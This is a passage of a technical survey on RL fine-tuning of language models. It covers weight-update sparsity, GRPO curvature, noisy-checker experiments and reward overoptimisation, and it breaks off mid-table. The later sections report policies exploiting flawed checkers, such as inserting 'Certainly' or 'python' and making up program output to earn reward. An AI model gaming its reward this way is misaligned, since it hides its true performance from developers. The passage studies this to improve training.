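SGD changed far fewer weights than AdamW. After training on mathematics, 99.99% of Qwen3-8B's weights were unchanged under SGD, compared with 91.3% under AdamW. The contrast between AdamW-trained reinforcement learning and SFT was already known. An earlier paper by the same group, *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), found that reinforcement learning left at least 68.5% of the weights unchanged in the public models it examined. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that reinforcement learning changes only about 5% to 30% of the weights.

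Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Most training runs compute in BF16, a 16-bit number format with only two to three significant digits. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) compared the BF16 weights before and after each GRPO step in five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99% of the weights stayed the same, although about 99% of the gradients were non-zero.

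A change must exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to alter its BF16 value. For a weight of 0.02 this is about $8\times10^{-5}$, while an Adam step at Miahi and Belilovsky's learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ is about $3\times10^{-6}$, so it takes about 26 steps in the same direction to change the BF16 value. The optimiser keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small changes accumulate, but the next forward pass uses the rounded copy. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate from the sizes of the weights alone that rounding would hide 95% to 98% of single-step updates. They also cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) that the sparsity disappears when the whole computation uses 32-bit numbers.

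On this account, the learning rate matters most, and reinforcement learning tends to need a low one. In the GRPO runs by Miahi and Belilovsky, rates above about $5\times10^{-6}$ made training unstable. The PPO runs on Qwen3-8B in *Do We Need Adam?* also fit this explanation. AdamW changed about 12% of the policy's weights and 61% of the critic's, and the critic's learning rate was ten times the policy's.

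The measured share of unchanged weights also depends on the threshold for counting a change. The papers by Mukherjee and colleagues treat two weights as equal if they differ by less than $10^{-5}$. BF16 values below about 0.002 are closer together than that, so a small weight can move to the next representable number and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) adjusts the threshold to the size of each weight and finds that 36% to 92% of weights are unchanged after reinforcement learning, against 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Earlier estimates of the unchanged share after reinforcement learning were therefore too high, but the share is still much larger than after SFT.

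The tolerance also affects the 99.99% figure for SGD. By the paper's estimate, AdamW's effective step sizes were mostly between 1 and 10, compared with 0.1 for SGD. Over 270 steps with a steady gradient, AdamW could move a weight by about $3\times10^{-4}$ and SGD by 10 to 100 times less, which is close to the tolerance of $10^{-5}$. Many weights that SGD moved would therefore count as unmoved. SGD's strong performance with such small changes to most weights is still notable.

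### The size and location of updates

The 2025 paper on small subnetworks instead attributes sparsity mainly to training the policy on responses it was already likely to give. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, provide some support for this. When they trained models on mathematics, the total change in the weights had a length of 6.5 for SFT, 2.36 for SFT on the model's own correct samples, and 0.78 for reinforcement learning. Switching to the model's own samples thus accounts for much of the reduction, and the rest comes from other differences between the methods.

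Adam complicates the explanation because it divides out the size of the gradient, so smaller gradients don't by themselves lead to smaller steps. Noisier gradients lead to a smaller total change because the steps partly cancel. Over 270 steps, a weight with a steady gradient moves by about $270\,\eta$, while one whose gradient is pure noise typically moves by about $16\,\eta$. Heavy sampling noise could therefore help explain both the near-zero cosine and the small, sparse updates.

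Ren and colleagues offer another reason. As the success rate on a prompt approaches 1, the advantages shrink and so do the RL updates, whereas they say SFT updates stay equally strong. This overstates the contrast, because the average SFT gradient also vanishes at an optimum, as in the one-logit example. However, when the data contain several different answers to similar prompts, the gradients of individual examples stay large and keep the weights jittering.

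*The Path Not Taken* examines the directions of weight updates in RLVR. A weight matrix can be written as $W=U\Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are its *singular vectors* and the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are its *singular values*, which measure how strongly $W$ stretches each direction. The *principal* directions are the singular vectors with the largest singular values. The paper reports that RLVR mostly changes the weights away from the principal directions and barely alters the singular values.

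Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, also found that the singular values barely changed, but they did not find the reported contrast with SFT. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a card game, first with SFT and then with PPO. In both stages the singular values changed by at most about 0.005. The angles between the old and new singular directions followed almost the same curve in both stages, from 25 or 30 degrees up to nearly 90.

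Those angles are weak evidence against *The Path Not Taken*. The method returns angles between whole subspaces, sorted from smallest to largest, so the rising curve doesn't show which singular vectors turned most. Tiny changes to a matrix can also cause large rotations. If two singular values are 1.01 and 1.00, adding 0.005 to each off-diagonal entry of the matrix turns the singular vectors by 22.5 degrees and changes the singular values by only about 0.002. The posted paper reporting the angles is also an early draft, with to-do notes still in the text. A better test would start SFT and reinforcement learning from the same model, match the size of their updates, and compare how much of each update lies in the principal directions.

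### Curvature and the sign of the advantage

The *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the gradient changes nearby. Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, derive it for a simplified GRPO loss without clipping or a KL penalty. Take a fixed group of $G$ responses $o_i$ with advantages $A_i$, and let $s_i=\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_i)$. The loss is $-\frac1G\sum_iA_i\,\pi_\theta(o_i)/\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i)$. The second derivative of a probability divided by that probability is $s_is_i^\top+\nabla^2\log\pi_\theta(o_i)$, so at the start of an update the Hessian of the loss is

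$$-\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^GA_i\Big(s_is_i^\top+\nabla^2\log\pi_\theta(o_i)\Big).$$

For SFT, the Hessian contains only $-\nabla^2\log\pi_\theta$, which is positive semidefinite when the logits are the parameters. Here the sign of the advantage determines the direction in which each term curves the loss. Since $s_is_i^\top$ is positive semidefinite, the term containing it curves the loss downwards along $s_i$ when a response has a positive advantage and upwards when the advantage is negative. A GRPO group contains both kinds of response, so the loss can curve downwards in some directions and upwards in others.

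In the one-logit example, $\nabla^2\log\pi$ equals $-p(1-p)$ for both answers, so those terms cancel because the advantages average to zero. The other terms remain, with $s=1-p$ for the good answer and $s=-p$ for the bad one. Without division by the standard deviation, the average curvature of the loss is

$$-\big[p(1-p)^3-(1-p)p^3\big]=-p(1-p)(1-2p).$$

This is the second derivative of expected reward found earlier, with its sign reversed, as it should be.

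Kim and colleagues combine GRPO with *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM) to keep training from concentrating on a few correct answers and losing the rarer ones. SAM moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it at the original weights. This favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights don't raise the loss much. To first order, SAM adds to each update a term that is the Hessian times the normalised gradient. They argue that this term slows the growth of the gap between common and rare correct answers. But their proposition assumes that the term's total effect on the gap outweighs the approximation errors, and within their expansion this assumption is equivalent to the conclusion.

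In the one-logit example, SAM computes the gradient at a slightly lower $z$, where the slope is smaller if the success rate $p$ is below 1/2 and larger if $p$ is well above 1/2. SAM therefore slows learning on hard prompts and speeds it up on easy ones. The experiments are consistent with this. Plain SAM cut average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 15.2% to 9.8%, and shrinking $\rho$ when the success rate was low raised it to 15.5%.

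The full method applies SAM only on every tenth step, with a shrinking $\rho$ and centred gradients. The main measure was Pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct. Pass@256 rose by 1.2 to 3.4 points in all six combinations of two models (1.5-billion-parameter Qwen and 1-billion-parameter Llama) and three GRPO-style algorithms, while single-attempt accuracy barely changed. In most cases the 95% intervals overlap. For Qwen with GRPO, for example, Pass@256 rose from 64.8% (±3.7) to 67.3% (±3.0) over three seeds. The result was clearer on a coding benchmark, where Pass@256 rose from 85.6% to 89.6%, but single-attempt accuracy fell from 56.7% to 54.5%, and the untrained model still had the highest Pass@256, at 91.5%.

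To check that the new policy was in a flatter region, Kim and colleagues added random noise to the weights and measured how much the GRPO loss rose on 32 prompts. It rose by 0.443 after ordinary GRPO and by 0.060 after Flat-RLVR. However, the loss is an odd measure of flatness, because a group whose responses are all correct or all wrong has zero advantages and so looks flat however much the noise changes the policy.

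Ren and colleagues changed the weights of trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models and measured the effect on task performance. Random changes hardly affected models trained with either SFT or reinforcement learning. Equally large changes towards a model trained on a different task lowered the SFT model's performance, while the reinforcement-learning model's performance stayed stable. Testing a random direction among billions is therefore a poor way to find the few in which a model is fragile.

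### Flat regions with and without a good policy

All these measurements describe a small neighbourhood of the weights that one run happened to visit. The policy with one shared weight $w$, whose expected reward can approach either 1 or 0.9, shows how little such a neighbourhood can reveal. A run that goes the wrong way reaches $w=-5$, where the slope has a size of 0.0060 and the expected reward is 0.894. A run that goes the right way reaches $w=5$, where the slope is 0.0067 and the reward 0.993. Both runs have small gradients, gentle curvature and steadily rising rewards. Only the reward itself tells them apart, and in a real run nobody knows the highest reward the network could reach. (The same ambiguity affects the gradient norm when developers watch it for signs of reward hacking.)

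The optimiser also determines where in weight space the gradients are measured. Mukherjee and colleagues recorded $\sqrt v$ and the momentum during AdamW runs, then used them to predict how SGD would behave. But SGD takes different steps and reaches different weights, where the gradients may have a different spread. Their later SGD runs confirmed the prediction, and those runs are better evidence of how SGD behaves than the AdamW statistics.

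## Experiments that corrupt the reward

An experimenter can flip a checker's verdicts at a chosen rate and compare the resulting policy with one trained on clean verdicts. Rad and colleagues predict that learning continues as long as Youden's index $J$ is positive. Experiments on errors that the policy does not learn to trigger mostly support this prediction, but the measured drop in performance ranges from almost zero to 30 percentage points. Much of this variation comes from differences in which verdicts change together and whether the checker repeats its mistake when it is given the same answer again.

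### Random flips on mathematics problems

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, using PPO without a KL penalty. The training program sampled four responses per problem and, with a chosen probability, reversed the verdicts on all four. Before training, the model scored about 5% on the MATH-500 benchmark. With 40% of problems flipped ($J=0.2$), accuracy peaked at 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. With 50% flipped, the verdicts carry no information, and training collapsed.

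The noisy run therefore kept 67 of the 71 points that clean training gained, but most of that gain did not depend on checking answers. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answer and rewarded the policy for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "we know that". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as responses grew too long to finish. So only the last 5.6 points of the clean run's gain needed a checker, and the run with 40% flips got 1.8 of them. By this rough comparison of peak scores, the flips removed about two thirds of the checker's contribution.

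Lv and colleagues conclude that a model must already reason well to tolerate noisy rewards. They found that Llama-3.1-8B did worse than Qwen even with clean rewards and tolerated noise poorly. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of checker errors, reports that Llama collapsed at a flip rate of 30%. At that rate $J$ is still 0.4, and the averaged equation predicts only slower learning, but it leaves out sampling noise. The average gradient is 0.4 times as long, so with the same sampling noise a batch must be about six times as large to estimate the gradient's direction equally well. Qwen could gain 65 points by changing its style, but a model that can't improve that way has to learn from the weak signal.

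### Flips of whole groups and single responses

Lv and colleagues flipped all the responses to a problem together because they expected independent flips to do little lasting harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found the opposite with GRPO. They trained on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, a benchmark with three unit tests per problem. The reward was the share of tests passed, or −0.25 for a response without a proper code block, and the noise never altered this penalty. They drew new flips each time a problem appeared, and evaluated the model on 90 other problems using the correct test results.

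They tried four ways of flipping 10% of the test results. The following are shares of tests passed, in percent, at the best checkpoint and at the last one:

| Unit that flips together | Qwen3-8B, best | Qwen3-8B, last | GLM4-9B, best | GLM4-9B, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean rewards) | 90.0 | 88.4 | 90.5 | 88.4 |
| All results in a group | 89.1 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| One test, for every response in the group | 89.3 | 88.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 |
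| All tests for one response | 86.4 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 83.5 |
| Each result separately | 85.4 | 85.2 | 87.5 | 86.4 |

At the best checkpoint, flipping whole groups lowered the score by less than one point, while flipping single responses or single results lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, but for both models, flips shared by the whole group did less harm than flips confined to single responses.

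GRPO normalises rewards within each group, so reversing every reward in a group, from $r$ to $1-r$, changes the sign of each advantage but not its size. If each group is reversed with probability $f$, an advantage $A$ becomes $(1-f)A-fA=(1-2f)A$ on average. At $f=0.1$, the policy learns at 80% of its usual speed, whatever its success rate. Flipping each reward independently also raises the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, except at a success rate of 50%, and this slows learning further. In large groups with pass-or-fail rewards and the same $f$, the speed is 80% at a success rate of 50%, 62% at 90% and 26% at 99%.

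Flipping verdicts independently also creates reward differences within groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, which reversing a whole group's verdicts does not. If each verdict in a group of eight correct answers flips with probability 0.1, the group has a 57% chance of containing at least one error. When exactly one verdict flips, the mislabelled answer gets an advantage of −2.6. The resulting updates average to zero, but they are large and become more common as the policy improves.

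PPO with a critic does not normalise within groups, so this argument doesn't apply to Lv and colleagues' runs. In those runs, the average gradient before clipping is $1-2f$ times the clean gradient however the flips are arranged, but flipping four responses together leaves fewer independent errors to average out. Independent flips could well be less harmful than grouped flips under PPO, and more harmful under GRPO.

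Plesner and colleagues tested more flip rates with whole groups, using three to six runs of Qwen3-8B per setting. With clean rewards, the policy passed 89.0% of tests, averaged over two late checkpoints. The loss was under one point at every flip rate up to 20%, 1.4 points at 25%, 2.0 points at 30%, and much larger from 40% upward. The losses at rates up to 30% are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and one point is less than one of the 90 test problems. At 40%, the share of programs that passed all three tests fell from 81.4% to 75.6%, but the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would pass was unchanged.

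Even when the error rates are equal in both directions, the distribution of GRPO's advantages depends on whether the errors occur together. Suppose that, in each group, the program rejects all the correct answers with probability 0.1 and, independently, accepts all the wrong ones with probability 0.1. If only one of these happens, every response gets the same reward and the group provides no learning signal. The advantages are unchanged in 81% of groups, zero in 18% and reversed in 1%, compared with 90%, 0% and 10% when a single random draw flips every reward in the group. The average is 80% of the clean advantage in both cases, but the independent errors produce half the variance. Exchanging the two error rates also gives the same distribution, so Plesner and colleagues could not use this design to find out whether false positives or false negatives do more harm.

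### Clipping, the KL penalty and the training budget

*Noise-Corrected GRPO*, a study by El Mansouri and colleagues summarised in *Checking the Checkers*, reports much larger losses. Independent flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending strongly on the model. The runs used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, and they did not clip probability ratios. Each of these choices can turn slower learning into a lower score. A run with a fixed number of passes cannot train longer to make up for slower learning, and with a KL penalty the optimum depends on $J$.

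If training takes several steps on the same batch without clipping, a wrong answer that the checker accepted by mistake gains probability on every step. Clipping stops that answer from contributing to the update once its probability ratio passes about 1.2. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the accuracy of the noisy run by about 6 points, so the lack of clipping explains some but probably not all of a 30-point loss.

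### Corrections for known error rates

If developers know how often a checker errs, they can try to correct for it. Cai and colleagues compare two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. One, the *backward* correction, is the earlier rescaling, $(r-\text{FPR})/J$, which magnifies noise when $J$ is small because it divides by $J$.

The *forward* correction needs only the false-negative rate, $\text{FNR}=1-\text{TPR}$. It multiplies the gradient of an accepted response by $\text{FNR}$ and that of a rejected one by $\text{FNR}-1$. With a false-negative rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 10%, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A correct response has an average weight of $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$, and a wrong one has $0.1\times0.2-0.9\times0.8=-0.7$, which is $-J$. On average, the update acts only through wrong responses, making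 them less likely, which is equivalent to following the true gradient scaled by $J$.

The program estimates the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. If the rule-based checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and the language model judges 6 of 60 sampled rejected answers to be correct, then about 60 of the 600 are correct. That gives a false-negative rate of $60/460$, or about 13%.

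Cai and colleagues tested this with a real rule-based checker. They report average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks over five runs:

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Rule with second opinions | Second opinions and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
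| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction improved scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker alone. A harsher synthetic test used a false-negative rate of 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, with a false-positive rate of 20%. Without correction, training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3 to 17.6, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9, respectively.

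It is less clear that correcting for noise produced these gains. The forward weights are exactly $r-\text{TPR}$, the noisy reward minus a constant. The backward correction also subtracts a constant, then divides by another. Subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change the average policy gradient, and uncorrected REINFORCE follows $J$ times the true gradient when the error rates are constant. Neither correction therefore changes the average direction of a plain policy-gradient step. However, Cai and colleagues also change GRPO's normalisation, because they pass the corrected weights straight to the clipped objective instead of standardising them within each group. A run with uncorrected rewards and no standardisation would separate the two effects, but their main synthetic comparison of five variants doesn't include one.

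This also fits how the methods respond to wrong estimates of the error rates. Accuracy hardly changed when Cai and colleagues gave the forward correction the wrong false-negative rate, as expected if the rate only sets a baseline. The backward correction did worse when they overestimated the error rates, which inflates its steps. Neither method can fix errors tied to particular questions. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the forward correction failed on wrong reference answers even when it had the true error rates.

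### Gains from random rewards

Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. In theory, random rewards should not improve a model, because the average policy gradient is zero when the reward is independent of the response. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

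Shao and colleagues start their explanation with clipping, which can make the average update non-zero even when the rewards are random. Once a token's probability ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2, only samples that push it back still contribute. A token with probability 0.9 can never reach a ratio of 1.2, because its probability would have to rise to 1.08. Its ratio can still fall below 0.8 and be pushed back up. Clipping therefore limits how far likely tokens fall but not how far they rise, so training strengthens the model's existing tendencies. Qwen2.5-Math already tends to work through problems in the style of computer code, and the paper links this tendency to the higher scores.

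Two later papers dispute parts of this account. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) argues that Qwen had seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark Qwen had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) calculates that the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal, and also finds gains on models outside the Qwen family. It attributes the gains to model strength.

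Existing habits are better supported than clipping as an explanation for the gains. Lv and colleagues' keyword reward experiment shows directly that a change of style can raise the MATH-500 score by 65 points. Clipping is doubtful as a general cause. Lv and colleagues' PPO runs also used clipping, yet training on Qwen2.5-7B collapsed when the verdicts were random, and Rad and colleagues saw almost no gain in code generation at $J=0$. Contamination could explain why the gains faded on newer problems, but not by itself why other model families gained. These studies differ in models, prompts and clipping settings, so nobody has yet isolated the cause.

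The problem also affects the noise experiments. Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. A small drop in score on an old mathematics benchmark under noisy rewards is weak evidence of robustness unless a run with random rewards shows how much of the gain from training depended on a working checker.

### Errors that repeat

When a program redraws its flips each time a problem comes up, every problem has the same positive $J$ in the long run. But if a problem's reference answer is wrong, the checker rejects the correct answer and accepts the same wrong one every time, so $J$ is negative on that problem even if its average across problems is high. Zhu and Kang studied such errors in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), using the model's own wrong answers as reference answers. According to *Checking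 the Checkers*, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong references and 9.8 points with 100%, and it fell further with each increase in the share of wrong references.

Unit tests make repeated errors too, because a wrong program that passes a weak test suite passes it every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of such errors in a preregistered experiment, meaning that the main test and its criteria were recorded before the results were collected. Two sets of GRPO runs used the same model (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct), 250 MBPP tasks and five random seeds, with 400 steps per run. They differed only in the tests that determined the reward. One set used MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other used the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Neither set had a KL penalty. The final evaluation covered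 128 other MBPP tasks and 164 tasks from another Python benchmark, HumanEval+, and always used the extra tests.

The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. On the held-out tasks, the policies trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 on the difference. Zhang had set 1.5 points in advance as the largest acceptable loss, and the bound was below this limit under all six methods of calculating it. If the evaluation favoured either group, it was the policies trained with the extra tests, because it scored programs with tests of the same kind.

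The bound is less reassuring when compared with how much the policies learned. Training raised the pass rate by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, or about 2 points overall, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain. Weak tests reduced the pass rate only slightly in absolute terms over this short training run, but the experiment can't show that the policies kept nearly all of the possible gain.

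Zhang found no detectable growth in false positives, meaning programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. They made up 14.5% of rewarded responses in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. New 800-step runs with two other models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, showed no detectable growth either. The Llama result is weaker evidence than the DeepSeek one, because with three Llama runs the experiment would probably have missed a rise of 4 percentage points.

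One reason may be that weak tests also accept correct programs. In the earlier loophole example, a wrong answer took over because the checker always accepted it and rejected some correct answers. Here, wrong programs that pass get the same full reward as correct ones, so they have no greater advantage within a group. Still, in 11.9% of groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so only errors were rewarded. But on the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different, so training had no single program to reinforce. The untrained models also made most of the same characteristic mistakes. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the models already made and did not teach them new ones.

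The extra tests also had faults. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong programs. The other cases included correct programs that a faulty extra test rejected, tests with invalid inputs, and timeouts. The confirmed share depends on the review rules, and it fell from 68.8% as Zhang refined them. The experiment therefore compared a lenient checker with a stricter but imperfect one.

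Damage could also be concentrated in a few tasks. On the 47 held-out MBPP tasks where the original tests were leaky, the Qwen policies trained with the extra tests scored 1.6 points higher than those trained without them, but the DeepSeek-Coder policies trained with the extra tests scored 1.4 points lower. Zhang treats these comparisons as exploratory, and they do not show a consistent effect. All the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote functions of at most 640 tokens. Larger models, or longer tasks with more ways to pass a test without solving the problem, could give a different result.

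### From synthetic noise to real checkers

Synthetic flips are good for testing the theory because the experimenter knows $J$ exactly and can hold it constant. They can show how a particular algorithm and model respond to a weaker signal, but not which responses a real checker gets wrong. Real errors are neither independent nor evenly spread. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected mathematics responses were correct and had been rejected mostly because of differences in language, format or notation. Another study found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight responses to the same problem, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of it.

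Real errors are thus more clustered than independent flips, but reversing the rewards of a whole group doesn't model them well either. A rule that can't parse a certain notation rejects every answer in a group, right or wrong. The rewards are then uniform and give no gradient, whereas reversed rewards would push the policy towards wrong answers. Noise that makes all the rewards in a group the same would imitate this failure more closely.

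Natural errors can also harm training far more than random flips do. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached 87.1%, close to the 90.0% reached with clean rewards, but training with a 4-billion-parameter judge peaked at 70.4% and then declined. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct test results. The smaller judge was wrong more often when it accepted a result, but its policy also produced more failures for it to misjudge, so the two runs don't isolate the effect of the judge.

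Learned reward models are also hard to compare with coin-flip noise because the variance of their scores can change along with their accuracy. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended questions using reward models with 85%, 75% and 65% accuracy. The policy trained with the most accurate reward model beat the other two by a net 4% and about 25% of comparisons, respectively. The variance of the reward models' scores fell with accuracy, from 0.194 to 0.116 to 0.067. The least accurate reward model therefore gave a flatter objective as well as more wrong rankings, while a coin-flip experiment reproduces only the wrong rankings.

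An overall error rate also doesn't show which tasks the errors come from. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recorded the share that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This share predicted which tasks would later produce false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 training tasks flagged this way, 45.9% of rewarded responses were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of all false positives, though for some of these tasks the extra tests are the ones that need repair.

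## Experiments in which the policy exploits the reward

Nothing has to go wrong with the optimisation when a policy exploits its reward. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}$ and $J_{\text{true}}$ be the policy's expected proxy reward and expected true reward. Under gradient flow on the proxy,

$$\frac{dJ_{\text{proxy}}}{dt}=\|\nabla J_{\text{proxy}}\|^2,\qquad \frac{dJ_{\text{true}}}{dt}=\nabla J_{\text{true}}\cdot\nabla J_{\text{proxy}}.$$

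The proxy reward never falls, but the true reward rises only while the angle between the gradients of the two rewards is below 90 degrees, and it falls once the angle exceeds 90 degrees. A run can therefore meet every condition of the standard convergence guarantee and approach a stationary point of the proxy while the true reward declines. Developers who record only the proxy can't detect this decline, so experiments on reward hacking need a setting where the true reward is known.

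### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, instead of people, to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They fitted proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to these labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-$N$ sampling. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell.

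Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Two curves fitted the change in gold score, with constants $a$ and $b$ that differ between the methods:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

Setting the derivatives to zero shows that best-of-$N$ peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and PPO at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Best-of-$N$ returns to its starting score at twice its peak distance, and PPO does so at $e\approx2.7$ times its peak distance. Without a KL penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of PPO steps, so a run that peaked at step 1,000 would return to its starting score by about step 2,700.

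Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$N$ curve from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The PPO curve can't be right near the start, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ under PPO and the same $a$, so their peaks came later and were higher. More comparisons also helped, although fewer than about 2,000 gave almost no improvement. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one but peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, so its effect on the gold score was like that of early stopping. (Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.)

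The true reward falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the responses on which the reward model was trained. Independent noise in the proxy would not cause the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the true reward keeps rising, on average by half as much as the proxy score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO curve also fitted methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, though a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

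The 2022 paper found no clean rule for how the turning point depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derive one by adding the KL divergence to their limit on the gain in true reward. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain is at most

$$\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2M)\}}$$

standard deviations. Moving further than $K\approx\log(1+2M)$ cannot raise this limit. That distance is 7.6 for a thousand comparisons and 14.5 for a million, so the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the data.

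This theory explains why gains stop, but not why they reverse. The proxy in the proof is the average true reward given the labels, so the expected proxy and expected true reward are equal for any policy, and optimising the proxy further cannot lower the expected true reward. A fitted network does not guarantee this equality. The experiments also used best-of-$N$ sampling and reweighted samples instead of training a policy. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation in peak reward and one in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2%, so the two fit almost equally well.

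### Planted errors

Pass-or-fail checkers can produce the same divergence, and here an experimenter can plant the error. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimals, in problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used DAPO for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four responses to each. The true reward was exact correctness. These are the success rates, in percent, on 500 further problems:

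| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Correct | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

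Random errors and consistent rejections by the checker mostly delayed learning. Even rejecting every answer in English only delayed it, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo inserted repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

Consistent false positives did lasting damage. When the checker rewarded the word "Certainly", the policy put it before mostly correct working. When the checker rewarded "python", the policy wrote something resembling a program and then made up its output. Both checkers give the highest reward to correct answers and to wrong answers that contain the rewarded word, and the policy learns to produce the word more easily than it learns the arithmetic. Once nearly every response contains the word, all the rewards in a group are equal, the gradient vanishes, and the policy's accuracy stops changing.

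To predict which outcome a planted phrase would cause, Egashira and colleagues measured how often the phrase appeared before training and its *conditional advantage* at that point. This is the average advantage, computed with the correct checker, of responses that contain the phrase. At a success rate of 20%, rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4. The conditional advantage in a large group is then $(0.3-0.2)/0.4=0.25$ if responses with the phrase are right 30% of the time, and −0.25 if they are right 10% of the time.

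They tested about 60 three-word phrases, with one training run for each. *Checking the Checkers* summarises the result as damage that follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues plot the two factors separately, and their four worked examples show why a product is not enough:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final success rate |
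|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 89% |
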